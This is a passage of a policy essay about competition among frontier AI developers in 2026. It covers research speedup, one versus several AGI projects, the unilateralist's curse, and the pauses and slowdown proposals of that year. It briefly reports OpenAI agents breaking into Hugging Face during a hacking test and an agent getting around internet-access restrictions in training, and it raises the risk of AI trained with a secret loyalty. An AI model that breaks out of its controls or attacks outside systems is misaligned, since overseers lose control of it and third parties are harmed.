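The August and November statements differ less than they seem to. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's pace with that before October 2025 and attributed only part of the increase to AI. METR also found that the interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. A doubling is therefore the best current estimate for Anthropic, and is compatible with a feedback loop below the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues. The agreement is not fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

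A jump by one company can have other explanations. Earlier in 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might simply be catching up, or might have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but catching up is harder to rule out. Anthropic's best released model was about three points behind OpenAI's at the end of September 2025 and level with it by June 2026, so the acceleration had not yet given Anthropic a lead among released models.

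According to thezvi, however, the acceleration is much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models, which are more capable than the ones the public can use. If companies keep their best systems for their own research, a public ranking could show a close contest while one company was privately increasing its lead.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy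 also slows the copying that has kept leads short.

### What to watch instead of the number of developers

In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. A count of organisations or their staff would not include these agents.

Suppose eight developers have 1,000 researchers each, so the effective number of projects is eight. One of them then starts running 30,000 agents. If 20 agents do as much useful work as one researcher, the effective number falls to 6.8. If it takes only two agents to match a researcher, it falls to 2.0. If all eight developers run 30,000 agents each, the effective number stays at eight, but total research effort is 2.5 to 16 times as large. In every case, a survey would count eight organisations and 8,000 researchers.

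The number of agents isn't a good measure of effort either. A company can double it by running twice as many weak agents, and outsiders don't know how many agents do the work of one researcher. The compute a company uses to run agents is a better measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say how large the share had become, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on such work.

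A company's share of the world's chips is easier to estimate from outside. It helps show who could benefit from automated research, but it changes slowly and would probably give little warning of a sudden acceleration.

The size of the lead, measured in both months and points, is a better guide to whether one developer is becoming dominant. If the lead grows in points but not in months, the whole field may be speeding up. If it grows in months, rivals are finding it harder to copy the leader. Public rankings could show either change late because they leave out unreleased models.

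The best warning of sudden change would be a measure of how much research automation speeds up progress, rather than of the share of tasks that AI leads. The most useful number is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 9%, against a threshold of about 15%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Outsiders therefore can't measure this effect without the companies' help. They can easily count the developers, but the count indicates little about how fast any of them is moving.

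## One project or several: the arguments and the attempts to slow down in 2026

Close rivals may push one another to take risks, so one possible remedy is to have fewer of them. Some people propose merging all Western AGI development into one project or creating a single international project. In 2026 the leading companies discussed a milder remedy, slowing down together while staying separate.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (who also wrote the 2021 forecast based on research effort) compare one Western project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good. But they call the essay a rough research note, and they are less sure of this guess than they are that nobody should be confident about the answer.

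### Racing, agreement and theft

A single Western project would have no Western competitor to beat, and in most race models fewer teams mean less danger. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and a government can regulate several companies. Competition can also reward safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, because customers notice a chatbot's wrong answers far more easily than a tendency to deceive the people who train it.

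Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. He is an interested party, and he concedes that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic's example also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, and he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate.

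Fewer projects would also make a pause easier to agree on. If a pause works only when every developer keeps to it, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the pause has a 66% chance of holding with four developers and a 43% chance with eight. Real companies watch one another, so they are more likely to all keep to the pause or all abandon it than if they acted independently. A single project could pause without an agreement, but its leaders would still have to be willing to stop. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a project created to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down at the crucial moment.

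Theft is a further concern, because anyone who steals a model's weights can use it without paying for its training. If each of five companies independently has a 15% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 56%. A merged project would have one set of defences instead of five and could draw on the government's security services. It would also be a more tempting target, but a merger would still lower the chance of a theft as long as the merged project's annual risk stayed below 56%.

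Hadshar and Davidson point out that a very large project has more staff and buildings to protect, and that the government could provide or require strong security at separate companies. They think a merger is more likely to keep model weights away from small groups than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with no wish to win could do harm by acting separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, the step is taken more often than it should be, because the most optimistic agent's decision is enough. The larger the group, the more likely that someone has badly overestimated the benefits.

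*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where winning bidders may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If each of four developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead with something dangerous, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 20 developers it is 64%. As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues defend a "principle of conformity", under which agents defer to the group, for instance by voting. If five developers with the same 5% error rate each decide alone, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 23%. If they vote, the chance that a majority wrongly chooses to go ahead is only about 0.1%.

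Those figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they make the same mistake, and the risk is 5% whether there are 20 developers or one. Merging also doesn't remove the risk if the merged project faces many decisions. If it makes ten, each with a 5% chance of error, it has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, the same as ten projects that make one decision each.

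*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that developers who understand the curse can also correct for it. Suppose a step is harmful, the errors in developers' estimates of its value follow a normal distribution, and 5% of the estimates wrongly show a benefit. If each of 20 developers went ahead only when the estimated benefit exceeded about 1.15 standard deviations of the error, the group's chance of a mistake would fall from 64% to about 5%. With the same threshold, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly still take a step that was as beneficial as this one is harmful.

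The correction works only if developers care about the common good and know roughly how many others face the same choice. In a commercial race, a company that goes ahead while everyone else holds back may win the market, so it has a reason to lower its threshold when it should raise it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that society benefits from people who act without permission. It quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every invention. But history is a poor test of the principle when a mistake would be impossible to recover from, because people can look back only if no such mistake has happened.

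The curse depends on how many people are able to act, and there can be many more of them than there are AGI projects. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone with enough hardware can misuse it, and the developer can't take it back. Merging the largest companies would do little about this if smaller ones kept publishing strong models.

### The concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. The project would have more resources than any separate company, and no outside competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, since competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and at lower prices. The project would also be closer to the US government, if only because a president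 with limited time could work more closely with one project than with several.

They fear that this would make a coup easier. People inside the project could train an AI with a secret loyalty to a particular person, and fewer independent experts would be able to discover it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the more extreme possibility that, if AI improves itself fast enough after AGI arrives, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

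Supporters of merging can reply that good rules would limit the project's power. The law could ban it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media, and many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company facing competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a project with a monopoly can decide to stop selling.

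Having several projects wouldn't guarantee a balance of power either, because one might pull far ahead. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the leader might have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, where effective compute includes gains from better algorithms. If compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, a tenfold gap equals roughly ten months of progress. Since GPT-4, rivals have matched each leading model within about three and a half months, so the rule would have changed little so far, but it would matter if automated research allowed one company to get much further ahead.

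Whether a merger looks worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. If merging would reduce that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship, and both outcomes are equally bad, then merging is worthwhile only when the original risk is above 15%. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and acknowledge that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who put it at 30% could accept all their points about power and still favour a merger.

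### How China might respond

A single Western project might reduce racing with China, because pooling the West's chips could speed up its progress and lengthen its lead. A longer lead would leave more time to slow down when systems became dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson think this argument could easily fail, because China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

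The earlier formula for dividing chips implied that merging the five American developers with the most compute would bring the largest training run forward by seven to ten months at most. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the lead could grow to between 14 and 17 months. If China's chips were split equally among three developers and China merged those developers too, it would gain about eight months, assuming the same fivefold growth. The American lead would then be between six and nine months, roughly the same as before the mergers, and both sides would have less time before AGI.

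A merged project could also be slower than the competing projects it combines. Hadshar and Davidson mention bureaucracy and the loss of innovation, and some of their critics think these would slow AGI considerably. That would be a reason to merge for someone who wants more time for safety research.

Some supporters think a merger is inevitable and want to shape it early. They argue that training costs are rising, that the leader might gain an unassailable advantage, and that governments will want control for national security. Hadshar and Davidson reply that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still profit. Governments can also work closely with several companies, as they do with defence contractors.

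### One international project

A project that included China would not provoke it in the same way. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, but says the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The objection about power is even stronger here, because the project might have no serious competitor anywhere. An international board could keep any one country from controlling the project, but only while the member states could still enforce the board's decisions.

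A partial merger might avoid some of these problems. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, along with safety testing. Several private companies would then adapt and sell its models. This would end the race to do ever-larger pretraining runs while preserving competition among sellers. But a lot of progress now comes after pretraining, as with DeepSeek's R1, so companies could keep racing at that later stage.

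### Openness and the size of the lead

Openness changes how far apart projects are in their progress, even if their number stays the same. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thinks that openness about safety methods and goals is probably beneficial in both the short and the long term. Openness about source code, scientific results and capabilities probably also helps in the short term, but it could bring rivals so close together that any developer who stopped to take precautions would lose the race.

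Gan's model of 2026 seems to contradict this, since in that model, publishing all findings immediately removes the incentive to race. But that result depends on complete openness, which leaves companies little to gain from getting there first. Companies in 2026 are much nearer to a situation in which they share enough to stay close to each other but can still keep the decisive step secret. Getting there first is then still valuable, and the leader has less time to be careful, so Bostrom's warning is more relevant.

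Openness also weakens the part of the case against merging that relies on outside scrutiny. Outsiders can check a single project if it publishes its safety methods and lets them examine its systems, though they would still need its permission.

### Pauses and proposals in 2026

Several developers slowed down during 2026 or proposed that everyone should. Their decisions fall into a rough pattern:

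| 2026 | Decision or proposal | Stated trigger | Part played by competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate | a rewrite of its safety policy | a pause now depends on having a significant lead |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | its agents' attack on Hugging Face | no stated condition |
| September | Amodei proposes limits on the pace of progress | faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | the limits need other companies and governments |
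| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | an agent's escape from network controls | no stated condition |
| November | Anthropic delays a training run by at least six weeks | higher safety standards, without an incident | no stated condition, but Amodei compares the delay with the lead |
| November | OpenAI proposes common limits on capability | models that are harder to monitor | the limits need other companies |

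Anthropic's February decision refers to competitors most directly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead. The commitment therefore depends on how close the nearest rival is rather than on how many rivals there are. Since leads between companies have lasted weeks or a few months, Anthropic may seldom have a significant one.

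OpenAI paused training twice after incidents involving its own agents. In July, a swarm of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company then paused part of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, another agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models.

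OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to stop, even though Anthropic matched it on some measures and had released a new model that same week. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". So strong competition doesn't always prevent a pause. After an incident, a company may have a good selfish reason to stop, because it can't rely on its own agents to stay within their limits. But competition may have affected how long the pauses lasted.

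### The call to slow down together

Amodei published his first call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. It used the phrase "pacing the frontier", which was already the title of an open letter from July. Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, whereas current models are worth studying. None of these reasons depends on how many companies are competing.

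His plan does depend on it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, without waiting for other companies. This makes Anthropic's behaviour easier to check but doesn't itself slow the company down. He then proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, he called for coordination with authoritarian states.

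Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But he later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

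Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises his advice as self-policing without a cartel. Meta was about seven points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index that month. A limit on the leaders might have helped it catch up, so its competitive position doesn't obviously explain why he disagreed.

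In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto argues that a slowdown was more realistic because two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier. Altman's reply therefore showed where Anthropic's closest competitor stood. Governments also had to agree, but according to Alberto, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

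The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September was more modest. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes provisions on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These provisions cover how companies check themselves and don't address how fast they train new models. The signatories included all five American developers within ten points of the best model on Epoch AI's September index, but none of the three Chinese developers in that range. Five close competitors were therefore able to agree when the agreement required little of them and the government wanted it.

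Critics of the September plan asked whether the leading company should have any say in the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed new limits. An equal delay for all companies keeps them in the same order, so it can protect the leader's position. This is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits would be a mistake.

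### Six weeks alone, 90 days together

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He attributes the delay to a need for better security and alignment, and says that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because, by his account, only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months.

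If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up half of that lead. That would fit the February policy, under which the company is more willing to wait when it has time to spare. But one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might instead have finished a round of pretraining and be using its chips for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Anthropic also wanted to protect its weights from theft, which would have been worthwhile even with no competitor close behind.

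A better clue to the effect of competition is the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a more advanced model help build the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the minimum he wants for everyone. Fear of losing ground is a natural explanation, though Anthropic may also regard the shorter wait as a trial. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments.

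According to the same article, he wants a law because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, and here the number of developers does matter, because each additional developer is another that might refuse to comply. His law would apply only to frontier companies, so smaller firms would not have to comply, but the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that the incumbents would write rules that keep newcomers out. If Le Pogam is right, a law meant to make several developers behave safely would also reduce their number.

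American rules would not bind Chinese companies. If all of it were lost time, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei supports export controls on chips partly for this reason. He rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes careful companies can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts consider his plan too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

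OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman write there that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is also Hadshar and Davidson's main argument for several projects. They still want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In some race models, such uncertainty keeps companies racing even when each would stop if it knew the others had stopped.

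OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed measuring the limits by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the company's figures on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have since scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, and he wants developers to promise not to cross certain levels until they can monitor their models better.

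Publishing these figures shows rivals how close they are, which, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, increases the danger. Pachocki accepted that risk because developers can't agree on a limit without a common measure. The measure is also flawed, because developers test on different text and a model can become more capable by reasoning longer without any change in its perplexity. No other developer had publicly adopted the proposal when The Vanguard USA reported it.

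Neither company has worked out how to check compliance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei would give verification and enforcement to public agencies or licensed testers, and rely partly on embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators have not received the same full access as employees, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Competition may therefore weaken the checks that are supposed to let competitors trust one another.

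### What the number of rivals explains

Closeness explains more of these decisions than the number of developers. It appears explicitly in Anthropic's February policy and in Amodei's account of the six-week delay, while nobody gave the total number of AGI projects as a reason. The number matters more for agreements, because every additional frontier company has to join. Google's behaviour suggests that this may be hard. Its head of AI, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's call in September, according to Alberto, yet Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases don't prove that Google broke a promise, because it hadn't agreed to any particular limit.

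The closeness of rivals also can't fully explain why a developer pauses. In mid-2023, no rival model scored within ten points of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, yet OpenAI did not adopt the six-month pause that an open letter had called for that March. In 2026, OpenAI had much closer rivals and paused twice, most likely because its systems had become capable enough to cause real incidents.

The events of 2026 don't show what would have happened with fewer developers. If there had been only two companies, OpenAI might have tested its agents more carefully and never had to pause. It might also have had the same incidents and kept them quiet, without competitors and outside evaluators watching. The number of frontier companies changed at the same time as models, public concern and the companies' finances, so its effect is hard to isolate. Researchers could learn more from a delay whose length visibly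 changed when a rival released a model or agreed to wait. Anthropic's postponed training run may provide such a case in January, because the company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress.
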